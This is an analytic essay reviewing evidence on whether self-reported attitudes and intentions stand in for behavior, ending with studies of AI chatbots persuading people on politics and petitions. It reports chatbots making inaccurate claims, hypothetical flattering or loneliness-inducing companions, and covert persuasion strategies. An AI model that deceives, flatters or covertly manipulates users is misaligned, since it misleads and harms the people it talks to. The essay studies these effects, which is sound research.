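A correlation between intention and behavior doesn't show that one causes the other. People who run every week usually intend to run next week too, but habit alone might keep them running. To find out whether intentions themselves affect behavior, researchers have to change them in a randomly chosen group and see whether the group's behavior changes too.

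*Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experimental tests in which a treatment had significantly strengthened intentions compared with a control group and researchers had then measured behavior. On average, intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behavior changed by d = 0.36, a little more than half as much when each is measured in its own standard deviations. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75 percent of the control group on intention, but only about 64 percent on behavior.

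The ratio doesn't mean that 55 percent of the people who formed a new intention carried it out, because a standardized difference between groups doesn't measure how many individuals changed.

This result agrees closely with the correlation of 0.53, though reviewers often present it as a disappointment by comparison. If that correlation were entirely causal, strengthening intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behavior by 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35 standard deviations, almost exactly what the experiments found. The agreement may be partly luck. Some treatments could have changed behavior in other ways, such as by teaching skills. Selecting only experiments with a significant effect on intentions also tends to exaggerate that effect, which makes the ratio of behavior change to intention change look smaller than it is.

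Other meta-analyses give different ratios. McDermott (2016) contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau's 2012 meta-analysis of physical activity experiments, in which intentions changed by d = 0.45 but behavior by only 0.15, a ratio of one-third. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to answering Festinger's question. It pooled about 200 experimental tests in which a treatment had changed one of the beliefs or attitudes that are supposed to shape intentions. Treatments that changed attitudes also changed intentions by d = 0.48 and behavior by 0.38, a ratio of about 0.8.

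Changing people's minds about health can therefore change what they do, though usually by less than it changes what they intend to do. The effect on behavior ranges from one-third to four-fifths of the effect on intentions, which is too wide a range to provide a standard correction for AI studies. If a chatbot raises intentions by d = 0.5, a researcher can't estimate its effect on behavior by multiplying by 0.55, particularly if the behavior is voting or donating rather than exercise.

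### What widens or narrows the gap

Most of the gap between intentions and behavior comes from people who intend to act and then don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". They can be numerous even when intentions predict behavior well. In an invented example, 60 of 100 people say they will sign a petition and 40 say they won't. Thirty of the 60 sign, and so do 2 of the 40. The correlation between intention and signing is about 0.47, close to the published averages, even though half of the people who said they would sign did not.

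People's actions follow their attitudes less closely when the act is difficult and social pressure is strong. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, analyzed 797 studies and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behavior for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure. When both difficulty and pressure were one standard deviation higher, the correlation fell to 0.30, and attitudes explained about 9 percent of the variance in behavior instead of 17 percent. Experiments that make it easy to act, for example by putting a link to a petition on the participant's screen, will therefore tend to find a smaller gap between attitudes and behavior than they would if participants had to find the petition themselves.

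A link on the screen also gives people an opportunity to act and reminds them to do so. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8 percent of healthy young participants forgot to do something they intended to do after a delay of five seconds. When the researchers divided the participants' attention, 24 percent forgot. Outside a study, people may also need to prepare, and some opportunities are brief. Someone who has decided to vote may miss the registration deadline.

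Delay gives people time to forget, meet obstacles or change their minds. Hagger and Hamilton report that meta-analyses have generally found that intentions predict behavior better when researchers measure the behavior sooner. The length of the delay matters less if the attitude or intention is stable. In one experiment in Glasman and Albarracín's data, participants stated their attitudes two weeks before acting, one week before and immediately before. The correlations with behavior were 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71 in one group, and 0.62, 0.56 and 0.78 in another. Sheeran and Webb consider stability the best indicator of whether people will act on an intention, and cite a study in which stability still mattered after six years. A questionnaire that participants complete straight after a conversation with an AI can't measure stability.

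Intentions can have almost no effect on habitual acts. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, found that people repeat well-practiced acts in familiar settings more or less automatically, while conscious intentions guide acts that are new, difficult or performed in changing circumstances. Signing an unfamiliar petition therefore depends on intention, while checking a phone or smoking after a meal is a matter of habit. If a chatbot strengthens a smoker's resolve to quit, the smoker still has to break the routine.

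The evidence on this point is not entirely consistent. In *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 267 studies, Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) found that habit predicted simple acts that people have frequent chances to repeat better than it predicted other acts, but they did not find that intentions predicted those simple acts any worse. According to Sheeran and Webb, some practice at first makes intentions more stable and thus easier to act on, and the act becomes automatic only after much repetition.

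Strong attitudes predict behavior better than weak ones. Glasman and Albarracín found higher correlations when people were confident in their attitude, could recall it easily or had heard only one side of the issue. A persuasive chatbot usually presents one side, so the attitudes it produces may predict behavior in the same session especially well. They may predict later behavior less well, once people have heard the opposing arguments. Repeatedly stating an attitude makes it easier to recall and strengthens its link with behavior, so a study's questionnaires can narrow the gap between attitude and behavior that researchers want to measure.

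Direct experience has a similar effect. One study in Glasman and Albarracín's data had people choose between unfamiliar brands of candy bar. Among those who had tried the candy, attitudes correlated at 0.78 with later behavior. Among those who had only seen favorable advertising, the correlation was 0.48 after one exposure and 0.69 after repeated exposure. Each group had only 25 to 54 people, so these figures are uncertain. Many people who discuss a policy or a charity with a chatbot also lack direct experience of it.

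Some of the gap between attitudes and actions arises because social desirability bias keeps people from reporting their true attitudes. Glasman and Albarracín note that attitudes predict behavior less well when people expect to discuss their attitudes with others. A participant may express support for a charity because a researcher will read the answer, then give nothing when nobody is watching. An audience can also change what people do. For example, someone who privately opposes a cause may sign a petition for it because a colleague asks them to.

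Hypothetical bias is the tendency to answer differently when a choice has no consequences, and it can affect people who aren't trying to impress anyone. In a study included in Wicker's review, Lawrence Linn (1965) asked white women in the United States whether they would pose with a Black man for a photograph that would circulate widely. Later, the women received what seemed to be a real request to do so. The two responses didn't match for 59 percent of them, and the mismatch was greatest among those who had sounded most favorable. Kruglanski and colleagues point out that agreeing could have lowered the women's social standing, a risk that was easier to ignore when the request was hypothetical.

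People also overstate how much they would pay for things. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 28 studies, James Murphy and colleagues compared what people said they would pay with what the same people or others paid when the payment was real. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so hypothetical payments were typically about a third too high, though in some studies they were several times too high. If the exaggeration is the same in the treatment and control groups, it distorts the amounts much more than the comparison between groups. A persuasive AI can distort that comparison more by raising what people say they would pay without changing what they actually pay.

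### When behavior is the noisier measure

A weak correlation between what people say and what they do doesn't always mean that the self-report is at fault. Junhua Dang, Kevin King and Michael Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, argue that behavioral tasks are often the less reliable of the two. Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives people the same ranking when they take it again. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it limits how strongly two measures can correlate:

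observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose self-reported self-control and self-control shown in behavior have a true correlation of 0.6. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and the behavioral task has a reliability of 0.40, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.35.

Many laboratory tasks have low reliability because they affect people so similarly, which is also why they work well in experiments. In the Stroop task, people name the color in which a word is printed, and nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount when the word "red" appears in blue. Experimenters can therefore detect the effect with few participants, but small random fluctuations are enough to change who ranks above whom. Dang and colleagues add that such tasks record a few minutes of performance under strict instructions, while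 questionnaires ask how people usually behave across many situations. The two may correlate weakly because they measure different things.

This argument applies most directly to tasks that stand in for a broader trait. If researchers want to know whether an AI can get people to sign a petition, the signature itself is the outcome of interest. But a single signature measures someone's commitment to protecting trees only about as well as a one-item questionnaire would. A committed person may not sign because they are in a hurry, and an indifferent one may sign out of politeness. Recording several acts on several occasions reduces this noise, just as adding items improves a questionnaire.

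Noise can also make a treatment look weaker than it is by increasing the standard deviation, which lowers d. If a behavioral measure has a reliability of 0.5, a true effect of d = 0.51 would appear as 0.36, the average in Webb and Sheeran's experiments. Part of the gap between intention and behavior in such meta-analyses may therefore come from noisy measures of behavior rather than from people failing to follow through. Reporting additional signatures per hundred people avoids this distortion, because that unit doesn't depend on how much individuals vary.

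## When can a self-reported outcome stand in for behavior?

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure or tumor size, because finding out whether a drug prevents deaths may take thousands of patients and several years. Surrogates save time and money, but they mislead researchers when a treatment improves the surrogate without helping the patient. Asking people whether they support a petition is easier than collecting signatures, but it carries a similar risk, because stated support can rise without more people signing.

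### How a surrogate can fail

The best-known failure of a stand-in outcome comes from heart medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats. Many prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppressed the extra beats, in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by first giving patients a drug, then randomizing those whose extra beats it suppressed to continue treatment or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

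As doctors expected, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate outcome, but they reduced survival instead of improving it. Extra beats did predict death, probably because they are a sign of a damaged heart. But suppressing them didn't repair the damage, and the drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms.

In 1989, the year the trial stopped using both drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a valid surrogate. Under Prentice's criterion, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. The surrogate therefore has to predict the true endpoint, and it also has to capture the treatment's whole effect on it. If T is the true endpoint, S the surrogate and Z the treatment a person received, the second condition is:

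P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The condition is that once we know someone's surrogate score, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the true endpoint. Extra heartbeats didn't meet it because the drugs also affected survival in another way.

The same thing could happen with a petition. In both invented scenarios below, 1,000 people talk to a neutral chatbot and 1,000 to a persuasive one. The persuasive chatbot wins 200 additional supporters in each scenario but produces more signatures in only one.

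| | Neutral chatbot | Persuasive chatbot, criterion met | Persuasive chatbot, criterion not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who support the petition | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| Supporters who sign | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Other people who sign | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Total signatures | 175 | 225 | 155 |

In the last column, the chatbot's pressure might have annoyed some people who would otherwise have signed, and some of the new supporters might have agreed only to end the argument. Supporters are still four times as likely to sign as everyone else. A researcher who checked only that support predicts signing would accept support as a surrogate for signing and conclude that the chatbot increased signatures, when it reduced them.

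Prentice's criterion is hard to verify. Researchers can't randomly assign people's attitudes, so people who reach the same level of support with and without a chatbot may differ in other ways. A small study may also miss a real difference. Medical statisticians therefore compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true endpoint. The equivalent for persuasion is to correlate effects on self-reports with effects on behavior across messages, prompts or models.

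### Four uses of a surrogate

Researchers use surrogates to show that an effect exists, estimate its size, rank interventions and identify the mechanism. A surrogate can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

To show that an AI affects behavior using a self-reported outcome, a researcher needs good reason to think that a change in that outcome brings at least some change in behavior in the same direction. The health experiments that Sheeran and colleagues pooled give some support for this, because treatments that changed attitudes also changed behavior on average. It is riskier to infer that behavior did not change because the self-reported outcome did not. A chatbot that reminds people of a registration deadline could increase turnout without changing anyone's opinion, and a study that measured only attitudes would miss the effect.

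A self-reported outcome can be used to estimate the size of an effect on behavior only if a given change in self-report corresponds to a consistent change in behavior. Experiments on health behavior have not shown that it does.

Ranking messages is in one respect less demanding than estimating the size of their effects, because only the order has to be right. If every message's effect on signing were a quarter of its effect on attitudes, an attitude scale would greatly overstate the effects on signing but still identify the best message. However, a self-reported outcome that reliably detects effects can rank messages incorrectly. Two messages may both increase support and signatures, but the one that increases support more may produce fewer signatures.

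To identify the mechanism, or why a message works, researchers often use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate state such as guilt or trust. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe has written most of the research on whether surrogates can rank messages. In *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (2024), he accepts that mediation analysis can help explain an effect, but only once researchers have shown that the effect exists.

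A correlation between how effective people rate a message and how much it persuades them can leave the direction of cause and effect unclear. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) analyzed two surveys about fear appeals, with 202 and 204 participants, and favored the view that rating a message as effective leads to persuasion. The surveys measured everything at one time, so the analysis had to infer the order of events from correlations. People who already agreed with a message could have rated it highly and also held the attitude it recommended, even if neither caused the other.

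### Why a correlation across people can't rank messages

Researchers often defend a surrogate by pointing out that people who score high on it also score high on the outcome that matters. In 2020, O'Keefe used invented scores to show why this doesn't justify using the surrogate to rank messages. In the example, five people see message A, five others see message B, and each person has two scores. O'Keefe left the scores abstract, but we can think of the first as a rating of the message out of 100 and the second as the number of pence the person donates out of a pound.

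| | A: rating | A: donation | B: rating | B: donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 90 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| Person 2 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| Person 3 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Person 4 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Person 5 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

Across the ten people, ratings and donations correlate at 0.94, so people who rate a message higher tend to give more. But message A has the higher average rating and message B raises more money, so a charity that chose the better-rated message would raise less. The condition-level correlation is −1 because there are only two messages, and ratings and donations rank them in opposite orders.

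Both results can be true because people differ much more than the messages do. The ten ratings and the ten donations both average 67.5. To calculate the correlation, we take each person's difference from the average on both scores, multiply the two differences and add up the products. Differences among people who saw the same message contribute 2,000 to the total, and the difference between the two messages contributes −62.5, which makes 1,937.5. Dividing this by 2,062.5, the sum of the squared differences for either score, gives a correlation of 0.94. Only the negative part matters for choosing a message, and it barely affects the correlation.

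O'Keefe also invented a second set of scores in which message A comes first on both measures, and the individual-level correlation is again 0.94. A researcher who knows only that correlation therefore can't tell whether the ratings rank the messages correctly or backward. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the correlation doesn't contain information about the messages' averages.

The atomistic fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about groups from correlations among individuals. It is the reverse of the better-known ecological fallacy, such as inferring from the higher average incomes of states with better-educated residents that better-educated people earn more. It also differs from Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship among individuals changes when researchers divide them into subgroups. In O'Keefe's example, people's ratings and donations rise together perfectly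 within each group.

In real studies, a relationship that holds across people can fail to hold across messages. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* describes research by J. Xu (2022), who found in one study that people who felt more shame also had stronger intentions to donate to charity. But when Xu compared appeals that aroused different amounts of shame, the more shaming appeals did not produce stronger intentions.

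A likely reason for such correlations is that some people are already prepared to act. A smoker who has set a date to quit may find an antismoking advertisement convincing and then quit as planned, while a committed smoker dismisses the same advertisement and keeps smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advertisement had no effect. O'Keefe points to studies in which people rated messages more highly if they had taken the recommended action before seeing them, so the messages couldn't have caused the action. People vaccinated against HPV (human papillomavirus) gave higher ratings to messages about the vaccine, as did people who had recently taken an HIV test to messages about testing.

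The fallacy is easy to commit. O'Keefe committed it in a 2018 article, writing that a strong correlation between people's ratings and outcomes would show that ratings could identify the better message. In 2020, O'Keefe quoted that passage as a particularly clear example of the mistake.

### Can ratings pick the better message?

The same 2018 article also contained the most direct test of perceived message effectiveness. O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages with both effectiveness ratings and a measure of persuasion, such as attitudes, intentions or behavior. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58 percent of pairs, which was not significantly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Across 35 studies, the average condition-level correlation between ratings and persuasion was −0.05.

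If the 151 pairs are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 66 percent, so ratings might still do modestly better than chance.

Comparing ratings with study results is also difficult because most messages differ little in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed common choices in message design and found a typical effect of only r = 0.10, or about d = 0.2. If one message is better by that amount and a study tests each message on 50 people, chance would put the worse message ahead in about 16 percent of such studies. Even ratings that always identified the better message would then agree with the studies only 84 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, 58 percent agreement would mean that ratings identify the better message about 62 percent of the time, which is still a poor basis for choosing between messages.

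The individual-level evidence is much more favorable. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message's effectiveness and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. It concluded that such ratings are valuable for developing campaigns. O'Keefe objects that this correlation has no bearing on which of several messages works best.

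Three replies to the 2018 article defended ratings in different ways. Joseph Cappella argued that perceived message effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Ratings are efficient, and people's answers to similar items tend to agree. But ratings can rank people reliably without ranking messages accurately, so O'Keefe's objection still applies to any evidence of validity that comes from individual-level correlations.

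Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that successful campaigns strengthen the case for using advertisement ratings to plan campaigns. A campaign's success is important evidence that its advertisements worked, but it doesn't show that ratings picked the best ones, because the rejected advertisements never ran and might have worked just as well.

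Seth Noar and colleagues emphasized that studies of perceived effectiveness differ widely in measurement and design, and called for more research. This is the most useful of the three replies, because some measures could predict behavior well even if the average measure does not. Some items are about the message ("This message is convincing"), while others are about its effect on the person ("This message discourages me from wanting to smoke"). The second kind should predict behavior better under the matching principle described earlier, because it refers to the person's own behavior.

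*Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions* (Baig, Noar and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings of a message with ratings of its personal effect among 703 American smokers who had carried messages on their cigarette packs for three weeks. In a joint analysis, ratings of the message were associated with paying attention to it, and ratings of its personal effect were associated with quitting behaviors, such as stubbing out a cigarette early. These results support asking about personal effect, but they can't show that the answers rank messages correctly. The correlations compare people rather than messages, the smokers reported their own quitting behaviors, and all the answers came from the same final survey. A smoker who was already cutting down might well agree that the message discouraged smoking.

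The dispute affects research on AI because studies of microtargeting, which tailors messages to people's personal characteristics, often rely on ratings. Tech Policy Press' *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI* describes an experiment by Almog Simchon and colleagues in which participants took a personality test and rated the persuasiveness of real political advertisements from Facebook. A language model had estimated how much each advertisement would appeal to people open to new experiences. The researchers justified using ratings by citing a meta-analysis that linked such ratings with attitudes and intentions. O'Keefe lists this justification as an example of the atomistic fallacy.

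Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) used similar ratings in three experiments, with 1,767 participants in total, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. People rated advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive, and a pop-up warning about microtargeting made no meaningful difference. The researchers acknowledge the objection about individual-level correlations and give two responses.

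Carrella and colleagues respond first by citing *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial of vaping prevention advertisements with 1,514 adolescents. They say that advertisements rated higher at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Measuring the outcome later is better than asking everything at once, but susceptibility is also self-reported, so the trial shows that one set of answers predicts another. The claim that ratings explain the effect also depends partly on differences between adolescents, who may have differed in their interest in vaping from the beginning.

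The second response is that their rating scale included attitudes and intentions, such as "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". This is a better argument, because intentions have done well in tests of ranking. However, the scale also includes items such as "Overall, I like this ad", which measures an attitude toward the advertisement rather than toward the party or policy it promotes. The experiments show that people find matching advertisements more persuasive and that warnings don't change their opinion, but they don't show whether those advertisements win more votes.

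### Attitudes and intentions do better

O'Keefe's later work is much more encouraging about other self-reports. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) examined 317 studies of 22 message variations, such as whether a message describes the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting. The analysis compared effects on different outcomes within the same studies, so that differences between studies would not distort the result. The relative persuasiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behavior. Intentions were an especially good guide to behavior, and O'Keefe recommends them as a convenient and accurate way to test messages before a campaign.

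This finding is compatible with the large gap between intentions and actions. Obstacles and forgetfulness can keep many people from acting on their intentions, but if these affect the audiences of two messages about equally, the message that creates stronger intentions will still produce more action. A charity could therefore use stated intentions to choose between two appeals, even though they would greatly overestimate how many people will donate.

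The finding also helps explain why perceived effectiveness performs worse. When people report their own attitudes or intentions after seeing a message, the researcher estimates its effect by comparing groups. When people rate perceived effectiveness, they judge the message themselves. They may rate it highly because it is well written, because they agree with its conclusion, or because they guess it would persuade somebody else, even if their own views haven't changed.

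The 317 studies provide limited evidence about AI. They compare ways of presenting a message, and many of these make little difference to any outcome. If two messages have nearly the same effect on both intentions and behavior, similar results on the two measures are a weak test of whether one can stand in for the other. AI systems may also vary in more ways than conventional messages do. One chatbot might persuade people with facts while another helps them fill in a form, and the second could increase signatures more than it changes opinions. Finding out whether the ranking carries over requires experiments that measure both opinions and signatures after conversations with AI, such as those by Hackenburg and colleagues.

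### How noise can hide a good surrogate

Measurement error can also make a surrogate look worse than it is. By the attenuation formula from the previous section, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The distortion is small when both measures are reliable. In the study by Baig and colleagues, the two rating scales had reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.90, and a model that separated out measurement error estimated their correlation at 0.82. The formula therefore predicts a correlation of 0.82 × √(0.94 × 0.90) ≈ 0.75 between the raw scores.

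The formula applies to messages as well as people. In a condition-level correlation, each message's score is its estimated effect, and the reliability of these scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between messages:

reliability = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance from chance)

Suppose researchers test ten messages on 100 people each. The true effects on support have a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25. The chance error in each message's average is 25 ÷ √100 = 2.5 points, and the reliability is 25 ÷ (25 + 6.25) = 0.80. For signing, the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If about 20 percent of people sign, the chance error is 4 percentage points, and the reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.20.

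If the true condition-level correlation is 0.90, attitudes predict very well which messages win signatures. But the researchers should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.90 × √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.36. With 500 people per message, the expected correlation rises to about 0.65 for the same messages.

Having few messages also makes the estimated correlation imprecise. With ten messages, an observed correlation of 0.36 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.81, which covers both a useless surrogate and a very good one. Researchers need many messages and many people per message to validate a surrogate for ranking. A weak correlation in a small study is therefore poor evidence about whether attitudes and behavior respond to the same things, and a researcher can't assume that the true correlation is high just because noise could have lowered it.

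### When the answer measures the harm itself

Some outcomes don't need a surrogate because they are states of mind. In a trial of a migraine drug, researchers ask patients whether their pain has gone, since the drug is supposed to relieve pain. Counting the additional pills patients take would be a less direct measure, because some people endure severe pain without taking anything and others take pills as a precaution.

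Similarly, a companion chatbot that makes its users lonelier has harmed them whether or not they go out less. The hours that users spend alone would be only a surrogate for loneliness, because some people are content alone and others feel lonely in company. Researchers who tracked those hours would need to validate them against self-reported loneliness.

The case for treating a false belief as a harm is more open to dispute. A chatbot might convince a woman that a vaccine she has already had causes infertility. She can't undo the vaccination, but she now misunderstands her own body and may worry for years. People also have an interest in not being deceived about matters they care about, even if they never find out. But most people hold trivial false beliefs that do them no noticeable harm, such as the wrong date for a battle. The case is therefore strongest for beliefs about important subjects,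 such as a person's health, family or government.

Researchers can measure misplaced certainty by comparing how confident people say they are with how often they are right. If someone says they are 90 percent sure of each answer but only 60 percent of the answers are correct, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. An AI that increases this gap has made the person's judgment worse, even before they make a decision. Misplaced certainty is harder to measure in a quarrel with a friend, because there may be no agreed answer about who is right.

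Self-reports of these states can still be wrong. People sometimes express beliefs they don't quite hold to support their side. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues found that paying Americans for correct answers narrowed the differences between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. An AI might also change how people use a scale. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every day may come to count those conversations as company and report less loneliness, even though they miss their friends as much as before. A questionnaire given right after a conversation can also detect certainty or comfort but can't show that it lasts.

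A self-report is the right outcome only for claims about the state it measures, and a single experiment can support one kind of claim better than another. Suppose a flattering chatbot makes a man more certain that he was right in an argument with his sister, and less willing to apologize. If the worry is that AI gives people unjustified confidence, his certainty is the right outcome, provided there is independent reason to think he was wrong. If the worry is that AI damages relationships, his unwillingness to apologize is a surrogate for what he does, and the researchers still need to find out whether he apologizes.

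## Does AI that changes political attitudes also change political action?

Two large studies published in 2025 did much to shape concern about political persuasion by AI. Both showed that a short conversation with a chatbot can change what people say about politics, but neither recorded whether anyone signed a petition, donated or voted. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues measured signatures as well as opinions in their petition experiments. Their chatbots affected both, but the versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures.

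### What the 2025 studies measured

The first study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, was published in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a partly different team. UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes and then rated the statements again. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 issues. The manuscript reports 76,977 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number at more than 42,000, perhaps because some people took part more than once.

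The persuasive conversations moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers call these percentage points, but each is a hundredth of the rating scale, not one percent of the participants. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Such a shift can't be compared directly with 10 additional signatures per hundred people.

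The study's best-known finding is a link between persuasion and information density, the number of checkable factual claims an AI makes in a conversation. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Some popular psychological techniques, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight instructions, information density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, although the 95 percent interval was very wide (0.09 to 0.99).

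When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Making up information didn't seem to help, because another model told to do so was no more persuasive. Between 36 and 42 percent of the change in opinion from talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

The second study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, dealt with real elections. It randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of two leading candidates. The main outcome was a preference score, which in the United States ran from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a think-tank summary, reports a shift of about 10 points in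 Canada and Poland, larger than in the United States.

Participants also said how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to an AI supporting a candidate with people who talked to an AI supporting the opponent. The Canadian and Polish figures are for AIs that were allowed to use facts.

| Election | Participants | Increase in people who said they would vote for the AI's candidate (percentage points) | Change in supporters' stated likelihood of voting (0–100) |
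|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 | Harris supporters +2.1, Trump supporters +2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 | No significant change for either side |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 | Trzaskowski supporters +4.4, no significant change for Nawrocki supporters |

The effects look larger in this comparison than they would against a neutral chat because the AIs pushed people in opposite directions. For example, the share of the pro-Carney group who said they would vote for Carney rose by 5.0 points after the conversation, compared with the 8.4-point effect measured between the groups.

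The evidence that the effects last is also mixed. More than a month after the American conversations, participants retained, on average, slightly over a third of their immediate change in preference. But when Lin and colleagues compared the two groups directly at that point, the difference in preference was no longer statistically significant.

All of these outcomes are self-reports, and some have no direct alternative. In the United States, researchers can check turnout against public voter records, but because ballots are secret, they can learn whom a person voted for only by asking. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two studies in *Science*, describes AI as effective but "not extraordinarily" persuasive. That fairly summarizes the effect on opinions but leaves open how much people's actions would change.

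### Petitions, donations and clicks

The two petition experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, had 14,779 participants, all UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. An AI with hidden instructions tried to persuade the treatment groups to sign, while the control group discussed a neutral topic.

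Every participant could then sign the petition with a name and email address. The researchers passed these details to the petition website without keeping them, so anyone who signed could expect emails from a real campaign.

| Outcome | First study (8,000 responses) | Second study (9,950 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
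| Donating from the participant's own bonus | +£0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicking to raise money, up to 100 times | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |
| Support for the petition, in standard deviations | +0.20 with facts about the issue, +0.07 with randomly chosen instructions | +0.15 |

The effects on signing are large. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomized experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were often larger than those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier studies varied a great deal. The increase from 12.8 to 19.7 points doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive, because the second study also used new strategies and replaced two of the petitions.

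The experiments show that AI can get people to do something quick and free, but they provide weaker evidence about acts that take money or effort. Participants donated from bonuses of between 50 pence and £4, and the AI increased donations by about 5 percent of the bonus. In the clicking task, each click raised 3 pence for the organization, so the additional 2.3 clicks were worth about 7 pence. The effect on clicks depended partly on a single petition, about child poverty, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left that petition out.

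The treatment groups differed from the control group in more than the arguments they heard, because they also spent about seven minutes thinking about the cause while the AI tried to get them to sign. A third group, in which the chatbot simply asked people to sign, would have shown how much the arguments added.

The researchers also paid people to have these conversations, and campaigns may struggle to get that much attention. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that slipped arguments into everyday use moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the effects found in studies have not appeared in real politics.

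### Attitudes and signatures did not rise together

The first petition study combined five AI models with three types of instruction, for a total of 15 conditions. For each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

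Some of the strategies in the second study aimed at opinions or feelings, while others aimed more directly at action. One gave facts about the issue, and another described what an individual signature could achieve. A third, called implementation intentions, had participants plan when, where and how they would act. Others appealed to emotion, to the participant's self-image or to the regret they might feel if they did nothing, and another led participants through a series of growing commitments. The last let the AI choose freely from all of these.

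Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. The free choice of strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and growing commitments (20.6). In the first study, facts about the issue raised support almost three times as much as randomly chosen instructions did, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points).

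In both studies, participants' own reports of how much they had learned also correlated strongly with the effects on attitudes (r = 0.87 and 0.85), but not with the effects on signing (r = −0.15 and −0.16).

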